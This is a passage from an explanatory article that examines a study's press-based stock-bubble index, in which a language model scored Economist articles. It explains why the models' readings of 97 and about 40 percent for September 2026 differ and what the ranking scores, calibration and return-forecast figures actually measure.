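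The rule used by Greenwood and colleagues would change the test in a more useful way, because it would also identify booms that did not crash. Suppose, hypothetically, that the index is equally high in every boom and low the rest of the time, so it detects booms perfectly but gives no information about which ones will crash. The researchers label only the booms that crashed as bubbles, and the other booms make up 10 percent of the months they treat as ordinary. When they compare bubble months with ordinary months, the index is higher in the bubble month 90 percent of the time and tied the other 10 percent. If a tie counts as half a success, the index scores 95 percent. If they compare only booms that crashed with booms that did not, the same index scores 50 percent, the same as chance.

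It was clear without the study's 796,000 articles that AI shares had boomed, so the comparison that matters for September 2026 is between booms that ended in a crash and booms that didn't. The researchers could take the 40 American run-ups, drop any for which the magazine printed too few relevant articles, and check whether its tone was darker before the 21 crashes than in the other 19 cases. They could then check whether tone still helped after accounting for volatility, trading and new share issues. They could also use a statistical test for explosive price growth to select the run-ups instead. None of the press accounts mentions such a comparison, and the 74 percent success rate they report for the index comes from comparing bubble months with normal ones.

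## How reliable press warnings have been

Articles in *The Economist* implied, on average, about a 20 percent chance of a major crash within six months. According to Sputnik, crashes followed only 5.7 percent of the time, so the articles overstated the risk by a factor of about 3.5. The researchers call this "crying wolf," though Grotteria adds, in a statement that Wilkins quotes, that a crash sometimes does follow the warnings.

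Luck can't explain the gap. The archive covers about 2,040 months, 5.7 percent of which is about 116. If the researchers counted crashes in a single market, and each crash accounts for the six months before it, there were about 19 crashes, or one every nine years. With the same underlying risk, there could easily have been 10 crashes or 28, but even 28 would raise the frequency to only about 8 percent.

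The size of the gap is less certain because it depends on how far prices must fall to count as a major crash, and the press accounts do not give the threshold. In April 1998 *The Economist* put "America's bubble economy" on its cover. The S&P 500 fell 19 percent between mid-July and the end of August, then reached a new high in November. The warning came true within six months if a 19 percent fall counts as a major crash, but it was a false alarm if the threshold is 20 percent. Some of the overstatement may also come from the language model's scoring.

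Under the six-month deadline, early warnings in a long bubble also count as wrong. If the dot-com bubble began in January 1995 and ended 63 months later, only about the last six months were within half a year of the final crash. A journalist who warned of a crash every month would have been wrong about 57 times, or somewhat less often if the market fall of 1998 counts, but right all 63 times that there was a bubble. The press can therefore be bad at predicting crashes and still be fairly good at recognising bubbles.

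Some warnings are right in one country and wrong in another. In June 2005 *The Economist* described the worldwide rise in house prices as the biggest bubble in history. American prices peaked the next year, and Irish and Spanish prices later fell much further than American ones. The magazine also considered Australian houses overvalued, but their prices never had a comparable fall.

### How exaggerated warnings can still be useful

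A source is well calibrated if the events it gives a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. The articles fail that test, but calibration alone doesn't make a source useful. Someone who gave a 5.7 percent chance of a crash in every month since 1843 would have been perfectly calibrated overall but told investors nothing about when to worry. It matters more whether crashes are more common after stronger warnings.

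Here is an invented record of 1,000 months that matches both of the study's averages:

| Months | Crash risk implied by the articles | How often a crash came within six months |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 16% | 3% |
| 300 | 22% | 6% |
| 100 | 38% | 21% |

Every figure in the middle column is too high. But crashes are seven times as common after the strongest warnings as after the weakest. A reader who knew this record could read 38 percent as 21 percent.

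Without that correction, relying on the articles produces worse forecasts than ignoring them. A common way to grade probability forecasts is to square the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 for a crash, 0 for none) and average the results, so a lower score is better. In the invented record, taking the articles literally scores 0.072, while ignoring them and forecasting 5.7 percent every month scores 0.054. Using the corrected figures of 3, 6 and 21 percent scores 0.051, only slightly better than ignoring the articles, partly because even the strongest warnings were usually wrong.

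The researchers compare the intensity of *The Economist*'s coverage with its past level, but the usual level can shift. Quinn, Turner and Walker (2025), in *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019*, built a monthly speculation index from the business and financial reporting of *The Times* and found four distinct epochs of speculation in Britain. If *The Economist*'s coverage also has epochs, an index that compares each month with earlier decades would raise alarms throughout the first years of a more speculative epoch, whether or not there was a bubble. Late in that epoch, a real bubble might hardly stand out.

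The *Times* series could also help with the railway mania, when *The Economist* was too new to have much past coverage for comparison. The series starts 58 years before the magazine's first issue, so researchers can use it to check whether the reporting of 1845 was unusual for the time.

### What the 74 and 94 percent scores measure

The researchers tested the index with a ranking score, the share of comparisons in which a bubble month has a higher index value than an ordinary month. Suppose the index was 30, 45 and 60 in three bubble months and 20, 25, 35 and 50 in four ordinary ones. The bubble month has the higher value in nine of the 12 possible comparisons, so the ranking score is 75 percent. Random guessing would average 50 percent.

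The score depends only on the order of the seven values, so tripling them all would leave it unchanged. An index built from exaggerated warnings can therefore still score well on this test.

According to Techkoll, the index scored 74 percent across all the labelled bubbles and 94 percent for the dot-com boom. The first figure is well above chance but far from reliable, since an ordinary month had a higher value than a bubble month in about a quarter of the comparisons. The second is excellent, but it covers only one famous bubble, and its months are not independent successes because the level of concern in a magazine usually carries over from one month to the next. A language model's knowledge of what happened later would also help most with this bubble.

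Other outlets describe the two figures differently. CFi.CN presents 74 percent as the share of bubble periods in which the index picked up the signal. Wilkins presents 94 percent as the index's probability of a bubble before the dot-com crash, and 24 Канал repeats this.

Techkoll's version is the most plausible, though it is third-hand. The share of bubbles an index catches depends on how high it must rise to count as an alarm, and CFi.CN does not give that level. Wilkins's version is hard to reconcile with Sputnik's report that the dynamic factor model gave 92 percent for the dot-com peak, although a different model or month could have produced 94. CFi.CN also treats the dot-com result as a better score on the same test that produced the 74 percent, which fits Techkoll's account but not Wilkins's.

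The 94 percent is a ranking score that measures how well the index separated dot-com months from ordinary ones. The 97 percent for September 2026 is a bubble probability, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that the warning is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2000. A ranking score for 2026 has to wait until someone can label the year as a bubble or an ordinary year.

### How often an alarm would be right

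When bubbles are rare, the share of alarms that are right can be much lower than a ranking score of 74 percent suggests. In the example with seven months, suppose any value above 40 sets off an alarm. Three months set one off, and two of them are bubble months. Now suppose there were 40 ordinary months instead of four, with each of the four values occurring ten times. The ranking score is still 75 percent, but only two of the 12 alarms are right.

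The same calculation for the actual index needs some assumptions. Suppose its values follow a bell curve in both kinds of month, with the same spread but a higher average in bubble months. If the two averages are *d* standard deviations apart, then

ranking score = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The √2 is there because the difference between two randomly chosen months varies more than either month alone. A score of 74 percent means that *d* is about 0.91, and a score of 94 percent means that it is about 2.20.

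Suppose also that 10 percent of months are in a bubble and that an alarm sounds whenever the index is at least one standard deviation above its average in ordinary months. Out of 1,000 months, 900 are ordinary, and about 143 of those set off a false alarm. With a ranking score of 74 percent, 46 of the 100 bubble months also set off the alarm, so 46 of 189 alarms, or about 24 percent, are right. With a score of 94 percent, 88 of the bubble months set it off, and about 38 percent of alarms are right.

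With the lower score, an alarm still raises the chance of a bubble from 10 percent to 24 percent. But even with the score from the index's best-known success, most alarms at this level would be false.

None of the press accounts gives the share of months that the researchers labelled as bubbles. The 10 percent base rate may be too high, since 22 bubbles of three years each would cover only about 4 percent of the months. The last column of the table uses that lower rate, and two of the rows use a stricter alarm threshold of two standard deviations.

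| Ranking score | Alarm level above the ordinary average | Bubble months that set it off | Alarms that are right, if 10% of months are in a bubble | Alarms that are right, if 4% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1 standard deviation | 46% | 24% | 11% |
| 74% | 2 standard deviations | 14% | 40% | 20% |
| 94% | 1 standard deviation | 88% | 38% | 19% |
| 94% | 2 standard deviations | 58% | 74% | 51% |

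A stricter alarm is right more often but misses more bubbles. With a score of 74 percent, it misses 86 percent of bubble months. A moderately high index in September 2026 would therefore be weak evidence of a bubble, while an extremely high one would be much stronger evidence.

The same assumptions show how high it would have to be. For an index value *x* standard deviations above the ordinary average,

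odds of a bubble after seeing *x* = odds before × *e*^(*dx* − *d*²/2)

With a 10 percent base rate, a 40 percent probability requires a value about 2.4 standard deviations above the ordinary average if the ranking score is 74 percent, or 1.9 if it is 94 percent. Such months are unusual but believable. A 97 percent probability requires a value about 6.7 standard deviations above that average with the lower score, or 3.7 with the higher. On a bell curve, a value 6.7 standard deviations above would practically never occur, even in a bubble.

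The 97 percent figure could still be right. The study's models use several scores and may extract more information from them than a single monthly value contains, and real index values may be extreme more often than a bell curve predicts. But if the 74 percent score is a fair guide to the signal's quality, 40 percent is much easier to justify than 97.

### The claim that a crash always followed

Sputnik also reports that a crash followed every time the bubble index rose above 40 to 50 percent. That would be a higher rate than Greenwood and colleagues found for even the steepest industry run-ups they studied, about 80 percent of which ended in a crash.

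Sputnik does not report how many cases lie behind the claim, and a perfect record means little if there were only a few. If the index passed the threshold in three separate episodes, a perfect record would still occur one time in twenty even if the true chance of a crash after such a signal were only 37 percent. With ten episodes, the true chance would have to be at least 74 percent for a perfect record to be that likely. Counting months instead of episodes would make the record look longer without adding much evidence, since one bubble can keep the index high for years.

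It is also unclear how the researchers chose the threshold. Anyone can look back at the record and set a threshold just above the highest false alarm, so that every past value above it came before a crash. A fair test would set the threshold using one part of the record and apply it to another.

The time limit also matters because share prices always crash eventually. Saying that a crash followed means little unless it had to come within a set period, such as two years. If the index passed the threshold in the autumn of 2008, it did so after the crash had begun.

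Sputnik does not specify which percentage the claim refers to. If it is the bubble probability from one of the models, the two lower readings for September 2026, at about 40 percent, were right at the danger threshold. If it is the index itself, those readings cannot be compared with the threshold. Until the number of cases, the time limit and the scale are known, the claim deserves little weight from investors.

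### Do journalists warn during bubbles?

Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School and Christian Stolborg of Copenhagen Business School analysed 5,306 cases over 43 years in which a share boomed and then crashed. They reportedly found that the press rarely warned of a bubble while prices were rising. This suggests that bubbles do not become obvious before they burst, which seems to contradict the London Business School and Cambridge study.

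"Too many warnings" and "hardly any warnings" can both be true because Grotteria and colleagues looked at how often a crash followed a warning, while Greenwood and Stolborg looked at how often a warning came before a crash. In the bell-curve example, an index with a 74 percent ranking score does badly on both measures, since most of its alarms are false and it misses more than half of the bubble months.

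The two studies also cover different kinds of boom. Most of the 5,306 shares must have belonged to companies unfamiliar to general readers, and a weekly magazine has little reason to warn about any one of them. A boom in a whole market, or in a company as large as Nvidia, attracts far more attention. Greenwood and Stolborg's result is therefore a better guide to smaller AI companies, whose shares could be in a bubble without any warning in *The Economist*, than to the AI boom as a whole.

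Chen and colleagues provide evidence that news can help predict bubbles. They used theories of bubbles to decide which features of market narratives to extract from the news. Most of these features predicted their measures of bubbles, and models that included them beat benchmark models on data not used to build them. This test is more demanding than a ranking score because the news had to improve on an existing forecast, not just be gloomier in bubbles than at other times. The result supports the general idea behind the bubble index, but not its particular numbers for 2026.

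Some investors take widespread talk of a bubble as a good sign. They argue that a bubble needs buyers who are confident prices will keep rising, and that if newspapers are full of warnings, many people must already have sold or stayed out. Prices would then already reflect the worry, and they could still rise if those cautious investors changed their minds and bought.

This argument wrongly assumes that people who think prices are too high will not buy. Many do, because they expect to sell at a higher price. Owen Lamont of Acadian countered, in his essay collecting *New York Times* headlines from the dot-com years, that Americans' constant talk of a stock market bubble in the late 1990s did not prevent one.

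The study's ranking scores support Lamont. If bubble talk were a sign of safety, the index would tend to be lower in bubble months than in ordinary ones, and its score would be below 50 percent. The score was 74 percent for all the labelled bubbles and 94 percent for the dot-com boom, the period Lamont wrote about. Hindsight in the scores or the labels may have raised both figures, but only a very strong effect could have raised a score from below 50 percent to 94 percent.

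The reassuring view is more convincing after prices have fallen. Mai and Pukthuanthong found that talk of panic in the *Times* came before higher returns, as one would expect if frightened investors had already sold. In print, fear that prices are too high can sound like panic over falling prices, but the two may have opposite implications for an investor.

Lamont does not treat bubble talk as proof of a bubble. In January 2026, when people had been arguing about an AI bubble for many months, his answer was "not yet." By November he put the chance at 70 percent, according to *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A main reason for the change was that the "smart money" was getting out of stocks.

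## Why one model gave 97 percent and two gave about 40

Lamont's 70 percent falls between the study's estimates for September 2026, which were 97 percent from the dynamic factor model and about 40 percent from each of the other two models. All three models used the same article scores, so the difference comes from how each one converts those scores into a probability.

Press accounts explain little about why the results differ. According to Wilkins, the models weighted the scores differently. The Intellectualist, relying on the technology publication Computing, attributes the lower readings to "two alternative statistical methods," which suggests that more than the weights changed. The press accounts do not name those methods or give their readings more exactly than "about 40 percent." They also leave out the methods' readings for the dot-com peak in 2000, the most important omission because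 those readings would show how worrying 40 percent is.

### How far apart the readings are

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 97 percent means odds of about 32 to 1 in favour of a bubble, while 40 percent means odds of 2 to 3. The first odds are nearly 50 times the second.

Dividing a model's odds of a bubble by the base-rate odds gives the strength of evidence its estimate implies, meaning how many times likelier such articles are in a bubble month than in an ordinary one. If 10 percent of all months are in a bubble, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9. An estimate of 40 percent then implies that the articles of September 2026 were six times likelier in a bubble month, and an estimate of 97 percent implies that they were about 290 times likelier. If only 4 percent of months are in a bubble, the two figures are 16 and about 780.

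A factor of six is believable for an index with a ranking score of 74 percent, but a factor of 290 would mean that articles like these hardly ever appear in ordinary times. That is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that journalists raise false alarms.

Readers may be tempted to average the three readings, but the answer depends heavily on how they do it. A plain average of 97, 40 and 40 is 59 percent. Many forecasters prefer to average the logarithms of the odds, which gives more influence to a confident estimate:

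log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The three log odds are 3.48, −0.41 and −0.41. Their average is 0.89, which converts back to a probability of about 71 percent. Neither average comes from the study.

| Way of combining the readings | Result |
|---|---|
| Middle reading | 40% |
| Plain average | 59% |
| Average of log odds | 71% |
| Plain average, counting the two lower models as one | 69% |
| Average of log odds, counting the two lower models as one | 82% |

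The last two rows matter if the two models with lower estimates are close variants of each other, since their agreement would then add little evidence. The log-odds method is also very sensitive to the most confident model's estimate. If the dynamic factor model had given 99.5 percent instead of 97, the plain average of the three would have risen by less than a percentage point, but the log-odds average would have risen from 71 to 82 percent. Averaging therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on the method chosen. It is more useful to ask how a model could reach 97 percent at all.

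### How a dynamic factor model works

Economists have long used dynamic factor models to combine figures such as employment, output and sales into one measure of the economy's health. Nobody can observe that health directly, and each figure is an imperfect sign of it. In the bubble study, the figures are presumably article scores, and the unobserved quantity is how speculative the market is.

The model has two basic equations. The first connects each score to the hidden factor:

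*x*ᵢₜ = *λ*ᵢ*f*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *x*ᵢₜ is score *i* in month *t*, *f*ₜ is the hidden factor in that month, and *ε*ᵢₜ is noise that affects only that score. The loading *λ*ᵢ measures how strongly the score responds to the factor. The second equation makes the factor depend on its own past:

*f*ₜ = *φf*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

If *φ* is 0.9, nine tenths of last month's factor carries over to this month. The term *u*ₜ is whatever is new this month. This second equation makes the model "dynamic."

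Neither equation produces a probability. That takes a further step, often an S-shaped curve fitted to past months that the researchers have labelled as bubble or ordinary:

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bf*ₜ))

The constant *a* sets the probability when the factor is at its long-run average, and the slope *b* sets how quickly the probability rises with the factor. The press accounts do not describe the study's equivalent step, so this curve only illustrates how such a step can work.

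An invented example shows the whole calculation. It has three scores, for speculation, valuation worries and regulators' warnings, each measured in standard deviations above its long-run average. Their loadings are 1, 1 and 0.5, and they are equally noisy. The value of the factor that best fits one month's scores is then

(speculation + valuation worries + 0.5 × regulators' warnings) / 2.25

where 2.25 is the sum of the squared loadings. The model doesn't fully trust a single month, so it moves its estimate only part of the way towards this value. In the example it moves halfway.

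In month 1 the scores imply a factor of 1.0. The previous estimate was zero, so the new one is halfway between them, at 0.5. In month 2 the scores imply a factor of 2.0. The old estimate of 0.5 shrinks to 0.45, and the new one is halfway between 0.45 and 2.0, or about 1.23. With *a* = −3 and *b* = 3, the curve converts that to a probability of 66 percent.

The last column of the table comes from a second invented model, which takes a plain average of the month's three scores, carries nothing over from earlier months and uses a gentler slope of 1.05. It is included for comparison and does not reconstruct either of the study's other models.

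| Month | Speculation | Valuation worries | Regulators' warnings | Factor the scores point to | Estimated factor | Factor model | Plain-average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 18% | 11% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.23 | 66% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.55 | 84% | 22% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.20 | 97% | 40% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.49 | 81% | 11% |

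In month 4 the two models give 97 and 40 percent for the same scores, although both give about 5 percent for an average month. The example uses slopes chosen to reproduce the study's gap, so the match isn't evidence about the study, but it does show that a gap this large can arise without an arithmetic mistake.

A real factor model estimates the loadings from how the scores move together. A score that rises and falls with the others gets a high loading, whether or not it has anything to do with bubbles. If the scores move together mostly because the magazine's tone varies between gloomy and cheerful, the hidden factor will measure how gloomy the tone is. The labelled bubbles can correct this only at the last step, when the curve converts the factor into a probability.

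### What could have produced the gap

In the example, different weights explain none of the gap, although they are the only cause that any press account reports. Putting the plain average for month 4 into the factor model's steeper curve gives a probability of 99 percent, slightly higher than the factor model's own. All three scores were well above normal that month, so changing their weights could not make the month look normal.

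Weights matter much more when the scores differ widely. Suppose speculation and valuation worries both score 2.5 in some month, regulators' warnings score only 0.3, and both models apply the steeper curve to a weighted average of the scores. A model would then give 97 percent if regulators' warnings had about 15 percent of the weight, and 40 percent if they had about 74 percent. Weights alone can therefore produce the study's gap, but only if some scores were alarming in September 2026 while others were close to normal, and the models weighted them very differently.

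The scores may have disagreed. Sputnik reports that several indicators had approached or passed their levels at the dot-com peak, so others may not have. A table of the individual scores for September 2026 would show whether they disagreed, and would be more informative than any of the three readings. Alarming valuations with no sign of investor mania would suggest a different kind of market from one with both.

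The second possible cause is that the factor model takes earlier months into account. Months 1 and 5 of the example have identical scores, but the factor model gives 18 percent for month 1 and 81 percent for month 5, because month 5 follows a period of alarm. The plain-average model gives 11 percent for both. Including earlier months is sensible because bubbles last for years and one quiet month does not end them.

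But memory raises a reading only if earlier months were more alarming. When alarm is growing, memory lowers the reading, as in month 4, when the factor model would have given nearly 100 percent without it. Memory could help explain the 97 percent only if coverage was calmer in September 2026 than shortly before. The monthly readings for that summer would show whether it was, but the press accounts include only September's.

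The slope of the curve has a much larger effect in the example. If month 4's factor stays at 2.20 and the slope falls from 3 to 2, the probability drops from 97 to 80 percent. With a slope of 1.5, it is 57 percent. The researchers can estimate the slope only from past bubbles, and 22 episodes is a small sample. A standard fit also makes the slope look more certain than it is, because it treats every month as separate evidence even though the months of one bubble closely resemble each other. Fits to small samples also tend to produce slopes that are too steep, because a few clear-cut cases can make bubbles look easier to tell apart from ordinary times than they will be in new data.

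A model can become overconfident in a similar way by counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose each of three scores is three times as likely to be this high in a bubble month as in an ordinary one. If the scores are independent, the combined evidence is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely in a bubble month, which raises the probability of a bubble from a base rate of 10 percent to 75 percent. If all three scores reflect the same few ominous articles, the evidence is only three times as likely, and the probability rises to 25 percent. The standard dynamic factor model assumes that the noise in each score is independent. A language model that scores the same article several times may well break that assumption, since an article with an ominous tone could score high on every measure.

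Finally, the dynamic factor model may have been working outside the range of its past data. Its 97 percent reading for September 2026 was higher than the 92 percent it gave for the dot-com peak. If 92 percent was its previous record, there were no past months at the 2026 level to show how often such months are in a bubble, and the 97 percent would depend on the shape of the curve beyond the data. An S-shaped curve keeps climbing towards 100 percent whether or not bubbles actually become more likely at that level. The risk is greater because the underlying archive apparently stops in 2013, and any change in the material used since then could have pushed the scores outside their past range.

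The slope probably contributed to the gap, since the weights alone could explain it only if the scores disagreed strongly. The researchers could test this by swapping one part at a time, for instance by giving the dynamic factor model another model's weights. If the reading stayed near 97 percent, the weights would not be the cause.

### The comparison with 2000

A bubble probability is a model's estimate of how likely it is that a bubble exists, not of how big the bubble is. A small bubble with all the usual signs could get 97 percent even if a huge one with unusual signs got 60. Still, the readings of 92 and 97 percent have encouraged the idea that the AI bubble is worse than the dot-com one. CFi.CN follows the comparison with a reminder that technology companies lost trillions of dollars in market value after the 2000 peak.

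The step from 92 to 97 percent is large when measured in odds, which rise from about 12 to 1 to about 32 to 1. The same proportional rise would take a 40 percent reading to 65 percent. But in the invented model, the hidden factor needs to rise only from 1.81 to 2.16 to produce that step, about half as much as it rose between months 3 and 4. A slightly more anxious house style in 2026 than in 2000 could account for a change of that size.

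The readings for 2000 and September 2026 may not use the same kind of information. Researchers can estimate a hidden factor for a past month using only the scores up to that month, or using the whole record. The second method gives a better estimate of the past, but an estimate for 2000 would then draw on articles from 2001 and 2002, after the crash had started. For September 2026, only the next few weeks of later articles were available. A fair comparison would use the first method for both, so that neither estimate drew on later articles.

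Interpreting the two readings of about 40 percent requires knowing what those models gave at the dot-com peak. If they gave about 45 percent, their 2026 readings are close to those for one of the clearest bubbles on record, and all three models show 2026 as similar to 2000. If they gave 90 percent, they put 2026 far below 2000, and only the dynamic factor model supports the comparison that made the headlines. Sputnik's report that all three readings are historically high is consistent with both possibilities.

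### Which reading is easier to defend

The best argument for 97 percent is that a factor model separates a shared signal from noise well. One score may jump because of a single odd article, but if several rise together for months, something has probably changed. The model also gave a high reading for the dot-com peak, as any useful bubble detector should. Its readings for periods without a bubble are less clear. A model that gave 92 percent in 2000 but also 85 percent in several ordinary years would deserve much less trust than one that stayed below 20 percent in those years.

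The ranking scores of 74 and 94 percent can't be used to choose between the readings, because they depend only on how each model ranks the months. Halving the slope in the invented factor model would lower its reading for month 4 from 97 to 57 percent without changing its ranking score.

A test of calibration would be more useful. The researchers could collect all the past months in which a model gave about 40 percent and check whether roughly two in five were bubble months, then do the same near 97 percent. A convincing result would be hard to get near 97 percent. Among 60 past months with such high readings, about two would be ordinary months if the right probability was 97 percent, and about five if it was 92 percent. Those 60 months might all come from two or three bubbles, and redating the start of one could change the result completely. The researchers should also test the models out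 of sample by fitting them to data up to, say, 1990 and grading their probabilities for later years.

The stronger argument for 40 percent is the modest quality of the signal, which makes extreme confidence hard to justify. The agreement between two models is weaker evidence, because all three used the same scores and a flaw in the scores would affect all of them.

A reading of 40 percent means a bubble is less likely than not, but it is still unusually high. The two lower readings are reportedly far above the historical average, though Techkoll doesn't say what that average is. If a model is well calibrated, its average reading over the whole record should equal the share of months that were in a bubble. If that share was between 4 and 10 percent, a reading of 40 percent is four to ten times the average.

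The paper's own language is closer to 40 percent than to near-certainty. Wilkins quotes its statement that current indices "are at levels that historically have been associated with bubbles," which is true whether the right probability is 97 percent or 40. Judging by the press accounts, 40 percent is the better estimate, and the 97 percent is better understood as a sign that one measure of press alarm has passed its level at the dot-com peak.

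A pension fund that would reduce its AI holdings at a bubble probability of 30 percent would do so under any of the three models. A fund that would act only at 60 percent has to decide which model to believe, and it has little reason to choose the one that gave 97 percent until the researchers publish a calibration test.

### What "up to 97 percent" leaves out

The models gave only three results, one at 97 percent and two close together near 40 percent. Sputnik and CFi.CN both use a phrase that means "up to 97 percent," and The Intellectualist writes "as much as." This wording is accurate, but readers could take 97 percent as the top of a margin of error, or as the highest of many results spread out below it. CFi.CN omits the lower results, so its readers could reasonably imagine that the others were 90 and 95 percent.

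London Business School drops the "up to" in its description of the article by Grotteria and Othen, and so does other coverage. According to the summary of *97 Prozent Blasen-Gefahr* (2026), a German article on the financial site FinanzNachrichten.de, an AI model has detected a stock market bubble with 97 percent probability. The German article appears to describe the same study and was online by 19 November, six days before the School's article. But in the study, the language model only scored articles, and a conventional statistical model turned the scores into a probability of 97 percent. A better language model might score the articles more accurately, but it would not make the statistical step more reliable.

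Reporting the highest of several estimates also creates an upward bias. If three models were each as likely to be too high as too low, and their errors were independent, the highest estimate would be too high seven times out of eight. The study's models use the same scores, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the bias smaller but not remove it. The bias would grow if the researchers added more models and reporters still quoted only the highest estimate.

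The phrase also leaves out the uncertainty within each reading. In the invented example, a slope anywhere between 2 and 3 would put month 4 between 80 and 97 percent, and problems with the scores, the labels or the choice of model could add more uncertainty. The press accounts give no such range for the study's dynamic factor model. Without one, readers have little reason to treat the 97 percent figure as more precise than "very high, according to one model of three."

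## What high readings have meant for later stock returns

Techkoll reports that high values of the bubble index tended to precede lower Nasdaq returns over the next 12 to 24 months. The press accounts leave out how much lower the returns were, which years the researchers used and how uncertain the estimate is.

A "lower" return can still be a gain. The Nasdaq Composite grew about 10 percent a year before dividends between February 1971, when it started at 100, and early December 2026, when it stood near 24,200. By that standard, a 4 percent gain in a year would count as a low return.

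Economists usually measure a link like this with a regression:

*R*ₜ = *a* + *bB*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *R*ₜ is the Nasdaq's return over the 12 months after month *t*, *B*ₜ is the index in that month, measured in standard deviations above its average, and *e*ₜ is the part of the return that the index doesn't predict. The reported finding means *b* is negative. If *a* were 10 and *b* were −5, an index value two standard deviations above average would lower the forecast return from 10 percent to zero.

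An index can be good at detecting bubbles and still forecast returns badly. If the dot-com bubble began in January 1995, someone who bought the Nasdaq in almost any month of the bubble's first four and a half years made money over the following year. The index's ranking score of 94 percent suggests that it was high throughout the bubble. If so, it would have forecast poor returns during some of the best years in the Nasdaq's history. The reported finding can still be true if the index was highest near the end of the boom, or if the losses after 2000 outweighed the earlier gains.

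### The 11 percent figure

CFi.CN reports that the index reduces the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's 12-month return by 11 percent, but does not identify the forecast used for comparison. The usual benchmark is the average of past returns. A forecast based on share valuations would be harder to beat, and an 11 percent improvement on it would show that journalists' words contain information missing from valuations.

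It is also unclear whether the error is squared. Researchers often report

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors with the index) / (sum of squared errors with the benchmark)

and an *R*² of 0.11 is an 11 percent cut in squared error. If a benchmark forecast typically misses by 25 percentage points, its squared error is 625. Cutting that by 11 percent leaves 556, and the square root of 556 is about 23.6. If the researchers instead cut the error itself by 11 percent, the typical miss falls to about 22.3 points.

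Both improvements imply a fairly strong link between the index and later returns, even though they look small. The table shows how strong the link is, assuming that the index is the only predictor, the benchmark is the average return, and the researchers measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the regression.

| | 11% cut in squared error | 11% cut in the error itself |
|---|---|---|
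| Typical miss that remains | 23.6 points | 22.3 points |
| Correlation between the index and later returns | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| Change in the forecast when the index rises by one standard deviation | −8.3 points | −11.4 points |

With the smaller effect and an average return of 10 percent, an index value two standard deviations above average would lower the forecast return to about −7 percent. If returns follow a bell curve, the Nasdaq would still have about a 39 percent chance of rising over the year, down from about 66 percent.

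These calculations are too generous if the 11 percent comes from the data used to fit the regression. Adding a variable to a regression never increases the squared error on those data, even if the variable is random noise. In an out-of-sample test, the researchers would forecast each 12-month return using only earlier data. The March 2000 forecast would then depend on the preceding decades, including the late 1990s. If the index was high in the late 1990s, the regression would have linked high values to later gains just as the market was about to fall.

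CFi.CN does not report which kind of test the researchers ran. Even an out-of-sample regression would not remove look-ahead leakage from the article scores.

### Why return forecasts are fragile

The Nasdaq began 128 years after *The Economist*, so about three quarters of the 170-year archive cannot be used to test this finding. If the test stops in 2013, as the archive apparently does, it includes roughly 500 monthly starting points but only about 42 separate 12-month periods, because returns that start in neighboring months overlap. The returns from January 2000 to January 2001 and from February 2000 to February 2001, for example, share 11 of their 12 months. For 24-month returns, there are only about 21 separate periods.

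If the 500 overlapping returns were independent, a correlation as strong as 0.33 would almost never arise by chance. With 42 independent observations, it would arise about 3 percent of the time, and with 20, about 15 percent. Twenty may be closer to the true number, because the index can stay high for years, and neighbouring years then repeat much of the same evidence. Statistical corrections for overlap are unreliable when a sample contains so few separate bubbles. Press accounts name four labelled bubbles, only three of which fall within the Nasdaq's lifetime.

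The whole 11 percent improvement could come from forecasts made around the 2000 peak, even if the index didn't help at any other time. Someone who bought the Nasdaq at the end of March 2000 had lost about 60 percent a year later, so a forecast of a 10 percent gain missed by 70 points. Squaring the errors gives such large misses much more weight. Over 500 forecasts with a typical miss of 25 points, the squared errors add up to 312,500, and 11 percent of that is about 34,000. If the benchmark missed by 60 points in each of the 12 months around the peak, and the index reduced those misses to 25 points, the reduction in squared error would be 12 × (3,600 − 625) = 35,700, enough to account for the full 11 percent. Recalculating the figure without 1999 to 2001 would test this.

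The long American record has the same weakness. Goetzmann and colleagues looked at every three-year period since 1792 in which an index of large American companies rose by at least half. Of 394 overlapping periods, 144 were followed by another gain of that size within five years, and only 50 by a complete reversal. But of the 65 periods in which prices at least doubled, seven were followed by another doubling and ten by a reversal. The balance between further gains and reversals thus depends on the threshold chosen. Goetzmann and colleagues warn that precise odds based on the cases at the highest threshold are anecdotal, because those cases may come from just one or two historical episodes.

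In Goetzmann and colleagues' data for 1926 to 2024, industries whose shares had boomed over 12 months had much lower average returns than usual in the next 12. When they subtracted the return of the whole market, the average after a boom was slightly higher than usual. A few market-wide crashes had probably hit several booming industries at once, lowering the raw average. A few bad years for all shares could also explain the Nasdaq finding, by making bubble talk look like a forecast about technology companies.

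Many other return predictors have failed on new data. *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal, 2008) re-examined well-known ones such as dividend yields, price-earnings ratios and interest rates. Most did poorly out of sample, and an investor using them would have gained little or nothing over assuming that returns would match their historical average. Much of the earlier success of several predictors came from the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. Goyal, Welch and Athanasse Zafirov later tested 29 newer variables. More than a third no longer worked even on the data used to fit them, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample.

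An 11 percent cut in squared error would be impressive against that record if it came from a genuine out-of-sample test. Mai and Pukthuanthong provide some independent support for the direction of the link, as they also found that talk of a stock bubble in the *Wall Street Journal* preceded lower market returns. They report that the predictive power of newspaper narratives has grown in recent years. But a link that changes over time is harder to use, because an investor can't be sure the past relationship still holds.

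The researchers could run a longer test by comparing the index with British share prices since the 1840s, or with the American series that Goetzmann and colleagues used. The Nasdaq is a favourable test for a bubble index because it had the most famous technology bubble. The finding would be much more convincing if high index values also preceded low returns in markets with less dramatic histories.

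### Internet searches as a warning

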